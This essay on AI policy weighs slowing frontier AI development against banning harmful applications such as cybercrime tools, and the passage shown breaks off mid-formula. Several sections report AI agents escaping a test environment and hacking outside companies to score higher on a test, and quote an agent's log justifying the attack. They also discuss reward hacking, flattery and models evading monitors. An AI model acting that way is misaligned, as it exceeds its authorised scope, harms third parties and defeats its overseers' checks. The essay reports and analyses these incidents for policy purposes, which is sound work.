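# Regulating the direction of AI development instead of its pace: can banning applications such as cybercrime tools replace slowing down?

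## Slowing AI or steering it: what the two proposals ask for

A government that wants to limit the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) can try to regulate the pace of its development or the direction. Pace-based regulation is meant to change how fast the most capable AI systems improve, whatever anyone uses them for. One example is a limit on the computing power a company may use to make its models more capable. Direction-based regulation is meant to change which capabilities and applications companies develop, whatever the overall speed. A ban on AI tools for cybercrime is an example.

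Pace got most of the attention in 2026, for two reasons. First, companies had begun to automate AI research by using AI systems to design and train better ones. When each new model helps build its successor, researchers call it recursive self-improvement, and many of them fear that it could advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the result. Second, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, revealed on July 21 that its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI had to pause model training. Its chief executive Sam Altman, until then a leading advocate of speed, said that "we may have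 to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to prepare.

### Frontier, general-purpose and open-weight models

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Training sets the values of a very large number of parameters, also called weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

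A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The term is relative, so a model can drop off the frontier just because a better one appears. Only a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, make frontier models, and they replace their models quickly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models could hardly produce one sensible line of code four years ago and now write most of the code that the big AI companies use.

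A general-purpose model can perform many kinds of task, including some its developer did not plan for. The same model can draft a letter, explain a tax form and look for flaws in software. Its developer can add safeguards (training, filters, account checks and monitoring) to stop people from misusing it, but cannot predict everything people will ask it to do.

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, so anyone can run it and alter it, including by removing its safeguards. A developer that keeps its weights private can watch for suspicious accounts and close them, but it can't take back weights once it has published them.

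### What the pace proposals ask for

The largest group of supporters asked for the least. On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies, including senior executives, published a short statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that these tools are for slowing down if that ever becomes necessary. The signatories wanted government involved because competition puts every company and country under pressure not to slow down alone. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reprinted the statement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that preparing for a slowdown is different from calling for one now. That difference probably explains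 how both OpenAI and Anthropic could endorse the statement.

The signatories did not describe the tools, but Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggested some a week later in *How to pace the US frontier*. They write for the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, and use "pacing" to mean controlling when AIs above a given level of capability are created in a given jurisdiction. Their simplest option is a temporary pause, which a government could enforce by making companies use all their computing power to run models for customers. A milder rule would let training resume but reserve perhaps 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for safety research that the company must publish, leaving about 5% for everything else. Another rule would let companies use a model for AI research only after a delay, perhaps nine months from the end of its training. Lifland and colleagues would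 most like a legal limit on risk, if a government could do it well. The limit might be a less than 1% chance per month of an existential catastrophe, as estimated by outside assessors. They concede that such estimates are subjective and that an incompetent or malicious government could misuse them.

None of these rules depends on what the customers are doing. Under the 70% rule, computing power counts towards the quota whether a fraudster or a hospital pays for it.

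Amodei had signed the July statement, and in September he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that companies must slow the improvement of their models. He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree, with government help, on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, the US and its allies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He wrote that pacing does not mean halting training. He thought that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to make models behave as intended.

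The November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), turned this into an outline for legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Under the speed limit, the most specific of the five, a company that trains a model with significantly greater capabilities than earlier ones would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei would also let the government block a model's release, or its training and use inside the company, if the risk to the public is unacceptable. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and it delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals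 training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how much a wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that far exceeds human ability at almost everything. A 60-day wait delayed it by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is modest because researchers keep working with the best AI model they already have, which is only slightly worse. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The two sets of estimates are consistent, but they come from the same group's modelling and so are hardly independent,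 and Lifland calls the uncertainty high. Both are well below the year or two that Amodei wrote about in September.

The AI Futures Project itself wants a much longer delay. Its *AI 2040*, published in July, describes a scenario in which the US and China strike a deal in 2029 and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. All AI research becomes public so that each side can see what the other is doing, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the report's six authors, told Axios that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights" (*First look*, 2026). *AI 2040* explicitly presents the deal as a recommendation, not as a best guess about what will happen. AI development continues during the delay, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans in the scenario do paid work, according to the summary *AI 2027's author returns with a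 plan to change the ending*.

A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on September 3 would go beyond delay. It would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily halt "advanced AI development" until a new federal regulator has rules and a review process in place. Violators would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The sponsors had not yet released the full text that day, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, does not say what counts as advanced AI, but it defines superintelligence as any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This definition sets a much lower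 bar than the usual one, and a prosecutor could argue that some existing frontier models meet it.

Slowing, pausing and prohibiting are therefore different requests. Slowing lets development continue at a lower rate, as Amodei's waiting period would. Pausing stops development until some condition is met, which for Sanders and Casar is a working regulator. Prohibiting forbids something with no planned end. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, the campaigner Andrea Miotti (2026) calls on governments to prohibit superintelligence now, without waiting for another accident. This prohibition belongs with the pace proposals because it caps general ability, whether the superintelligence is for medical research or for war. It resembles a rule about direction in that it names a thing that nobody may build.

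### Direction-based regulation and its three targets

Treating the choice as only between faster and slower assumes that AI is following one route towards superintelligence. The economist Daron Acemoglu is among the best-known critics of this fixed-path assumption. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a reply to Amodei's September essay, holds that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable". Karpf argues that new technologies develop towards whatever makes money, and that regulation changes what makes money by rewarding some uses and punishing others. Karpf's main concern is who gets to decide, and whether the industry should police itself. Legislators would still have to turn the general point about incentives into rules.

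Such rules can be mild, as when a government pays for research it wants or makes companies liable for harm. Amodei favours liability too. In a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he writes that AI companies should be liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. An application ban is stricter, as it legally prohibits making, supplying, possessing or using AI for a named purpose.

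A rule about direction can apply to the capabilities developers train into a model, the products companies and criminals offer, or the ways people use them. To see the difference, suppose a gang wants to break into a hospital's computers, lock the patient records and demand a ransom.

A model that can find unknown flaws in software and write code to exploit them could give the gang a way in. A rule about capabilities would apply to the developer long before then, requiring it either not to train this ability or to remove it before release. Sanders and Casar's bill includes such a rule, alongside the pause and the ban. Their new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, and one of the bill's two examples is "conducting unauthorized cyberattacks". The word "unauthorized" makes the rule hard to draft because it refers to the attacker's lack of permission, not to a skill.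 The hospital's own security staff look for the same flaws by much the same methods, with permission. Finding flaws in software is a dual-use capability, one that serves both harmful and legitimate ends, and a developer who removes it takes it from the hospital as well as from the gang.

Or the gang might buy a subscription to a chatbot, advertised on a criminal forum, that writes fake login pages and malicious code on request. This chatbot is a crime tool, meaning software built or sold mainly for committing offences, and a rule about products would forbid anyone to make or sell it. The chatbot may be an open-weight model that someone else trained, with its safeguards removed and a new name. The rule would apply to the seller's service, but not to the underlying model or to anyone else who runs it.

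The gang could also use an ordinary AI assistant instead of a special tool, one that millions of people use at work, and disguise its requests as a security exercise. A rule about uses would apply to the gang members themselves. Breaking into the hospital is already a crime in most countries, with or without AI, so the new rule might add a heavier sentence, or an offence that prosecutors can charge before the break-in happens. It would leave the defenders free to work. But it would influence what companies develop only indirectly, by making criminal customers scarcer and less profitable. If it failed to do that, it would be an ordinary criminal law with no effect on what companies develop.

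Amodei's waiting period is worded as a restriction on use, but it is a pace rule. For at least 60 days, a company could not use its new model to build the next one. The aim is to slow the whole frontier, and the restriction would apply even if every later application of the next model were harmless.

### Combining the two

A government can both slow AI and steer it. Sanders and Casar put a pause and a rule about capabilities in one bill. Amodei writes that "we need to not only steer in the right direction, but also slow down". In a September letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI safety called coordinated pacing probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe from the companies' rush. They had already passed what they regard as the strongest such laws in the country, and evidently did not think them enough.

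People who want AI to slow down do not agree on how much. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try hard to negotiate an international deal. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Amodei's plan to easing off the accelerator in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver should stop. The Decoder reports in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* that the signatories of the July statement are just as divided. One OpenAI researcher who signed it thinks the world may soon need an indefinite ban on AI development, while another signatory opposes any stop.

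People who agree that government should steer AI still have just as much to argue about, starting with what to regulate. The dispute is sharp over open-weight models. Someone who values them can accept a ban on crime tools and criminal uses but will resist a rule about capabilities, because a developer who cannot monitor users after release may be able to comply only by not publishing. Companies faced this issue in the summer of 2026, when an open letter defending open models circulated. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic did not sign it. Three days later, Anthropic published its own position, in which Amodei warned that people could misuse models for cyberattacks and also said that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights.

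Legislators need to know when an application ban can replace a slowdown. A ban is better suited to the case of the hospital gang. The gang can commit its crime with models that exist today, so slowing the development of next year's models would not stop it, whereas a ban on crime tools at least targets its supplier. A ban is much less suited to the July break-in, where nobody had sold a crime tool and no criminal was using one. The agents attacked Hugging Face because they were trying to do well on a test, and OpenAI, which ran the test, had not intended the attack. For most serious offences, the prosecutor must prove intention or knowledge, and here a prosecutor would struggle to find a person who had either.

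## Checking whether AI development has more than one possible path

Steering only makes sense if AI development could go in more than one direction. Critics of the pacing proposals argue that it could, and that a debate about speed distracts people from the choice. Their argument combines several claims, and some have much better support than others. Written out as premises, it runs:

1. Incentives, government policy and ideology determine what kind of AI companies build, so different incentives would produce different AI.
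2. AI that can do everything a person can do is one option among several, and full automation is a choice.
3. AI agents have broken into other companies' systems because of narrow training targets, not because superintelligence is near.
4. Developers can improve the abilities people want without also creating dangerous ones.
5. Governments have changed the direction of technologies before and could do it again with AI.

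Critics seldom say outright that a model can have good abilities without dangerous ones, but a rule about capabilities depends on this. For example, a government that forbids developers to give models the ability to hack assumes that the models can still be useful without it. A ban on selling crime tools does not require that assumption.

### Incentives, policy and ideology

Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, complains in *AI's biggest secret* (2026) that almost everyone in the industry sees human-level AI as inevitable and that much of the discussion ignores the fact that people have a choice. His slides for a World Bank talk in May, *Not All Is Well with AI* (2026), explain why market incentives may push AI in a bad direction. Governments in rich countries subsidise capital more than labour, which gives companies a reason to replace workers with software instead of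 training them. Big technology companies make their money by selling software to other large companies, and automation tools are easy to sell that way. Building a good tool for electricians requires knowledge of their work, which technology companies mostly lack. Acemoglu also blames an ideology, going back to Alan Turing and the 1950s, in which the goal of the whole field is to build a machine smarter than people. Independent scientists might have pursued other goals, but by his figures companies alone account for 57% of AI research and universities alone for 12%.

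Others apply the same reasoning to frontier AI. *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026) argues that companies keep retraining models at the largest possible scale because markets reward it, not because the technology requires it. In the interview *Harvard Expert* (Farrar, 2026), Alexander Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and worked on AI policy in the Biden administration, blames market incentives and talk of a race with China. He says governments should not passively accept that superhuman general-purpose AI is inevitable. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) treats inevitability as a story that technology leaders spread, in which only they can keep humanity safe from what they are building.

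Hardly any supporters of pacing dispute the point about incentives. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, approvingly quotes Amodei's warning of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), an early case for taking a slowdown seriously, even argues against the idea that technology follows an inevitable path. Grace guesses that people "make real choices about technology" and that the economic forces they face are weaker than most people think. Her definition of slowing down includes moving people and money from dangerous AI research to other research, which many critics of pacing would call steering.

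Someone can want AI to slow down without believing that its development has only one possible path. They need only think that competition now pushes the leading companies towards general systems, and that nobody is likely to change this soon. The argument from incentives gives them some support. A company loses customers to its rivals if it alone slows down, or if it alone gives up general-purpose models to make tools for electricians. A government that wants either slower AI or a different kind of AI has to change what is profitable for all the companies at once.

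### Full automation and the alternatives

In a Social Europe essay responding to Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, Acemoglu describes the path he would prefer. People learn from a few examples and from one another, while AI models need enormous training sets and are good at finding patterns in them. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to use AI to imitate people. He wants AI to do what people cannot, so that people can do more. For example, it could help an electrician with a diagnosis or a nurse with interpreting symptoms. He adds that four decades of digital automation have concentrated the gains at the top and produced disappointing productivity growth.

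Part of the essay has dated quickly, notably its description of AI models as yet to demonstrate genuine creativity. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, quotes Dwarkesh Patel recalling that in September an AI system took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the hardest in mathematics. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem. Acemoglu himself praised AI's work on proofs in an August interview with Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*. He said that only someone with their head in the sand could still call AI a "stochastic parrot", a machine that strings together plausible words. His case for AI that complements people still stands, because it depends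 on how machines differ from people and on what happens to jobs, not on machines staying weak.

Tools for electricians, nurses and teachers could all run on the same general-purpose model, which Acemoglu thinks is more realistic than a separate model for every field. The shared model could probably also find flaws in a hospital's software, so a country could get all the worker-friendly AI he wants and still have the same problem with hacking.

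In *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) poses a different choice, between a "Singleton" future, in which trustworthy people build one supremely powerful AI before anyone else does, and a "Plural" future, in which almost everyone has access to powerful AI. Safety depends on good design in the first and on checks and balances in the second. Naam expects accidents and malicious use in the plural future, but he thinks concentrated power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century, whereas the fear of runaway AI comes largely from thought experiments. He published this three days after OpenAI disclosed the July break-in, which was at least a small real example of agents acting outside their developer's control.

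Naam's two futures differ in who holds AI, and the models could be equally general in both. In the plural future, both the hospital and the hospital gang would have a powerful model. His preference for that future even counts against some kinds of steering. If only a few large companies could afford to comply with a rule about capabilities, the rule would lead to fewer AIs in fewer hands.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) rejects the idea of AI as a potential superintelligence. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies without anyone thinking of them as a separate species. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, shares much of this scepticism but argues that the best sceptical arguments show, at most, that AI will improve more slowly and unevenly than believers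 in imminent superintelligence expect, and that society will change more gradually. They don't show that AI will develop in a different direction. Williams is describing where AI is going under present conditions, and Acemoglu where it could go under different ones, so both could be right.

### Distorted intelligence

Acemoglu's newest argument, in *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* (2026), is that the break-ins by AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic resulted from what he calls distorted intelligence. If the break-ins were early signs of superintelligence, the case for slowing down would be strong, but his explanation is more ordinary.

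Reinforcement learning is a kind of training in which the developer scores what a model does and adjusts its weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The score only approximates what the developer wants. Companies base it on things they can count, such as user approval, completed tasks and benchmark results, and a model can raise these by flattering users or cheating on the test. Companies also keep adjusting the weights of one large model to make it better at coding, legal work or advanced mathematics. Acemoglu suspects that each round of training may fit the model too closely to that round's targets and distort its behaviour elsewhere. He admits that nobody can know for sure, because the models are so complex and opaque.

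The log of the OpenAI agents' reasoning fits this account. In it, an agent acknowledged that attacking an outside system was beyond the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Anthropic blamed its own incidents partly on "recklessness". In *Vi har bygget en motor* (Agenda Magasin, 2026), the Norwegian version of the article, Acemoglu thinks AI may simply be like a car with a good engine whose steering and brakes do not work. He compares the usual interpretation to a supercar that has developed a will of its own and wants to take the wheel from an inferior driver.

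This is a better argument than one Acemoglu used to make. In an earlier article he wrote that AI came nowhere near true reasoning, described the harm it was already doing, and concluded that people should "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence". *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* replied that this was like saying that because climate change is causing hurricanes now, nobody needs to worry about famine later. Acemoglu now accepts that AI is capable and offers a plausible mechanism for its misbehaviour. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) also traces the Hugging Face attack to training that rewards results, but argues that under current methods more training can make a model less safe, because the model gets better at evading the monitor.

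The contrast with superintelligence is the argument's weak point. The economist Joshua Gans, in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (2026), replies that the agents were "super AND distorted". AI safety researchers have always worried mainly about highly capable machines that pursue badly specified goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of a machine that is told to make paperclips and harms everyone by doing so. Amodei argues for pacing on similar grounds. He fears that a swarm of agents no worse behaved than OpenAI's, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. In September he worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

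Acemoglu also predicts, in a sentence that Gans quotes, that today's AI, "a brittle house of cards", will become more likely to malfunction and collapse as people demand more of it. If he means performance, the evidence so far is against him. Williams cites work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, showing that the length of software tasks frontier models can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled every three to four months since 2024. METR also found that Anthropic's models had improved at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It relied on Anthropic's unpublished data and the company's own measure of capability, so, as Smith notes, outsiders have to take much of this on trust.

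There are still good reasons to doubt that superintelligence is close. Smith summarises an article in which Naam argues that AI can automate only short parts of the research process, and that each further advance takes exponentially more money and computing power. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas agree about the rising cost, though they find that progress has sped up. But rising costs would slow progress rather than cause a collapse. If Acemoglu means that misbehaviour gets worse as models take on harder tasks, he may well be right, and that would give his opponents another argument for slowing down.

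The diagnosis also points to a remedy other than banning applications. Acemoglu wants simpler training targets that are harder to game, and models that stay within defined fields. A government could push companies to make these changes, but not by banning cybercrime tools. He also says that people should not rely on frontier models until they are safe to use. If nobody yet knows how to make them safe, that comes close to asking for a pause in their use.

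### Do abilities rise together?

A rule about capabilities works best if abilities are independent. A developer could then build a model that programs very well but is bad at breaking into computers. If every ability rises with general ability, the only sure way to keep models from hacking well is to keep them from getting much better at anything, and the rule becomes a limit on the pace of development.

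Some evidence comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared 15 benchmarks in pairs using rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks rank models in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank on a coding test is therefore almost as useful for predicting its rank on a mathematics test as for predicting its rank on another coding test.

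Some of the correlation between benchmark scores comes from differences in when models were released. A model from 2025 will beat one from 2019 at nearly everything, whether or not the abilities are otherwise connected. Epoch AI warns that this raises correlations between benchmarks that cover a wide range of release dates. Some of the benchmark pairs it compared also had only about five models in common.

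A second analysis, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, measures how well a single number can summarize a model's benchmark scores. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. That sum accounted for about half the variation, and its weights were all positive, so a model that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others.

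People's test results show a similar pattern. According to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, people's scores on different cognitive tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50, and a general factor accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found a stronger pattern in 39 AI models from 2019 to 2025. All 28 pairs of the eight benchmarks were positively correlated, and one component explained about 90% of the variance. The long period probably accounts for part of the difference from Epoch AI's figure, and the choice of benchmarks may account for more.

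We can't tell from these numbers why scores rise together. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it gets a model that is better at everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, each needing its own work, and developers improve all of them because customers want models that do everything.

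Epoch AI's "Claudiness" finding is a small piece of evidence that AI development has more than one possible path. After accounting for general capability, Epoch AI found a second, much weaker pattern in which some models were good at agentic computer tasks but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that fitted this pattern best were all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this had not made its models exceptional at mathematics. Epoch AI does not consider this strong evidence, and Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis suggests that the weakness in mathematics did not last. Claude may have improved at mathematics because it improved at everything, or because Anthropic paid for training in mathematics. Developers spend heavily on specialised training data, which would be odd if general ability were all they needed.

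Strong narrow systems show that an AI can excel at one task and be unable to do others. AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, played the board game Go better than any human and could do nothing else. The AI that earned Demis Hassabis and John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel prize in chemistry predicts the structures of proteins but cannot write a fake login page. The correlations include few such systems, because almost all the models in the data are general-purpose. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model may score low on its capability index despite being very capable in its own field. The correlations therefore describe the models that companies chose to build, and are weaker evidence about what they could have built.

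But Go and protein structures are very different from ordinary office work. Hacking is close to programming, since both involve finding mistakes in code, and programming is one of the things customers most want from AI. Epoch AI sorted its benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", so its figures do not measure hacking separately, but coding is surely the closest category. Williams reports that AI systems had already found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software by November.

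Hacking is also easy to train deliberately. In the article that Smith quotes, Patel argues that AI has overtaken the best humans wherever developers can check its answers and let it practise thousands of times. A break-in is easy to check, since the attacker either gets in or does not. So even if AI's abilities depend on what developers choose to train, hacking would be among the easier ones to add. In that case, a developer could make a real difference by declining to train it. Declining would make much less difference if most of the skill comes with good programming, as seems likely. Whether a developer can remove a single ability after training is a separate technical problem.

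### Has policy redirected technology before?

Economists have a theory of when this works. Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion, Leonardo Bursztyn and David Hemous set it out in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012), which is about pollution. In their model, researchers can improve either a clean technology or a dirty one, and they go where the profit is. Call the current quality of the two technologies C and D. With other things equal, the profit from clean research relative to dirty research is proportional to

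(C / D)^((1 − α)(ε − 1))

Here α is the share of machines in production, between 0 and 1, and ε measures how readily buyers switch between the two technologies. If they switch readily, ε is greater than 1 and the exponent is positive, so the better technology attracts more research and gets further ahead. Suppose clean technology is half as good as dirty technology and α is one third. Clean research then pays about 40% as much as dirty research if ε is 3, and less than 2% as much if ε is 10.

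Without intervention, the economy keeps relying on dirty technology. A tax on dirty production and a subsidy for clean research can shift it to clean technology. If the two technologies are close enough substitutes, the government can stop intervening once clean technology is ahead. If they are poor substitutes, it has to continue. In either case, delay makes the shift harder because dirty technology keeps improving, leaving clean technology further behind.

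The economic model captures much of Acemoglu's complaint about AI if general-purpose models take the place of dirty technology and narrow or worker-friendly tools take the place of clean technology. Companies are far ahead with general-purpose models, so further research on them pays better, and a government that wants something else should act early. But this reasoning depends on the government being able to tell clean technology from dirty. A government can tax coal without taxing wind power, but it cannot as easily tax only the harmful side of a dual-use capability.

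Aghion, Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues tested the theory on the car industry in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016). They collected patents from 80 countries and sorted them into clean ones, such as those for electric and hybrid cars, and dirty ones for combustion engines. Car makers operate in different mixes of countries and so face different fuel prices, which let the economists compare companies. A company that faced 10% higher fuel prices, taxes included, produced roughly 10% more clean patents and also produced fewer dirty ones. Companies with a long record of dirty patents tended to stay with dirty technology, as the theory predicts.

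Car makers' response to fuel prices is good evidence that a government can change what companies invent without telling them what to invent. It supports measures such as liability, which would make some kinds of AI more expensive. It is less useful for judging a ban on crime tools, because car makers are legal businesses that respond over years, while the seller of a criminal chatbot is already breaking the law and can change the product in a weekend.

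Acemoglu's historical example is the Industrial Revolution. For decades after about 1750, machines replaced workers while real wages stagnated or fell. Conditions improved from the 1830s, which Acemoglu attributes to political reform, labour organisation and a redirection of technology. His slides do not show how much each contributed. Even if redirection mattered a great deal, conditions took some 80 years to improve, so the example offers little reassurance to people worried about AI in the next five years.

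Governments and scientists have also delayed or abandoned technologies. Grace lists cases that she guesses had substantial economic value, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. In the 1970s, researchers halted some experiments on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they had agreed on guidelines. Grace also mentions penicillin, which nobody tried to stop. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to develop a drug from it until 1939.

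The list refutes the idea that people always build whatever is valuable and possible. It can't show how often restraint succeeds, because Grace picked cases in which something had held a technology back. Most of them are delays or prohibitions, so they support a slowdown at least as well as steering. Several also had a natural checkpoint, because a vaccine trial needs a regulator's permission and nobody can hide a nuclear power station. A government could probably find a checkpoint for training a frontier model, which takes a large data centre, but removing the safeguards from an open-weight model takes far less equipment and doesn't require anyone's permission.

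Human gene editing is the closest case to an application ban, because scientists may edit genes for many purposes but in most countries may not edit them to make babies. A scientist in China did it anyway and went to prison, but only after the children were born. There has been no rush to follow him, though there was little demand for edited babies in the first place. Grace argues that an AI likely to destroy its makers is worthless to them, so they would build it only by mistake. That gives some hope of restraint on superintelligence if people come to agree about the danger, but no hope of restraint on crime tools, because these harm the victims while the buyers get what they paid for.

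## Deciding when a targeted ban does better than a general slowdown

A government can ban one harmful use of AI or slow down all AI development, including good uses. A ban places little burden on lawful users, but it only works against harms that come from a use the law can name. The choice therefore depends on where the harm comes from and how much of it each policy would prevent.

### An invented example

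Suppose AI has three uses. Use A is office work, such as drafting letters. Use B is programming, including finding software flaws. Use C is a chatbot sold mainly to criminals, which has a little value for the security researchers who study it. All the numbers are invented and could be in billions of dollars a year.

| Use | Benefit | Harm | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| B | 60 | 20 | 40 |
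| C | 5 | 80 | −75 |
| Total | 165 | 110 | 55 |

A ban on C removes all of C's benefit but only half of its harm, because some sellers ignore the law or move abroad. A slowdown removes 30% of every benefit and harm in the table.

A further harm, K, does not come from any particular use. The July break-in by OpenAI's agents was one example, and the loss of control that many researchers fear would be a far larger one. The slowdown reduces K by 60%, but the ban does not reduce it.

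| Policy | Net result if K is 0 | Net result if K is 80 |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 55 | −25 |
| Slowdown | 38.5 | 6.5 |
| Ban on C | 90 | 10 |
| Both | 63 | 31 |

If K is 0, the slowdown is worse than doing nothing, because the three uses together do more good than harm and the slowdown removes 30% of both. The ban prevents 40 of harm and gives up 5 of benefit, a net gain of 35.

The ban gains 35 whatever K is, so someone who thinks loss of control is science fiction and someone who expects it within five years should both want it. They will disagree about whether to add a slowdown. With the ban in place, a slowdown loses 30% of 90, which is 27, and prevents 60% of K, so it is worth adding once K exceeds 45.

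Without the ban, a slowdown gives up only 30% of 55, or 16.5, and is worth having once K exceeds 27.5. So the ban replaces the slowdown if K is between 27.5 and 45, but isn't enough if K is above 45. The ban removes some of the harm, so the remaining uses of AI are more valuable on balance and slowing them down loses more.

Nobody knows K. If it is a loss of 1,000 from a catastrophe that may never happen, its expected value is 10 for someone who puts the probability at 1% and 100 for someone who puts it at 10%. The break-even probability is 4.5%, so the first person should reject the slowdown and the second should support it. Both estimates are within the range that reasonable people believe.

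Judging the ban requires more ordinary facts. It only has to prevent more than 5 of the 80 units of harm from C to be better than no policy. Careless drafting is the bigger danger, because if the wording also ended use B, the net result would fall from 90 to 50, which is worse than no policy. If the ban prevented only a tenth of the harm from C, the result would be 58, and losing just 8% of use B would then make the ban worse than no policy. It therefore matters how much harm gets past real bans, and other fields offer some evidence.

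A slowdown should be judged by how much of K it prevents for each unit of benefit lost. A short waiting period might eliminate 5% of the benefits and harms of use and prevent 20% of K. It would be worth adding to the ban once K exceeded 22.5, a lower threshold than for the stronger slowdown. A government therefore can't reject all slowdowns by showing that one sacrifices too much benefit.

The example is too simple in at least two ways. It assumes that the government knows from the start which uses are harmful, and that its policy has no effect on what researchers invent. Economists have built models that drop these assumptions.

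### Adopting AI while its harms are unknown

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful. In their model, each sector uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows at first whether the new technology has seriously harmful uses. If it does, the harm comes to light at a random time, in what they call a disaster, and some of the sectors that have adopted the technology cannot switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to get rid of language models even after finding that students learn less with them.

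Each year without a disaster slightly lowers the estimated probability that the technology is harmful. If p is the current estimate and λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would occur if the technology is harmful, then p falls at the rate λp(1 − p). If p is 20% and λ is 5%, p falls by about 0.8 percentage points in the first year.

A sector should switch when the immediate gain is larger than the expected loss. If the new technology suits every sector equally well, the condition is

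N − O > pλs × [ O/(r − g_O) + (h − 1)N/(r − g_N) ]

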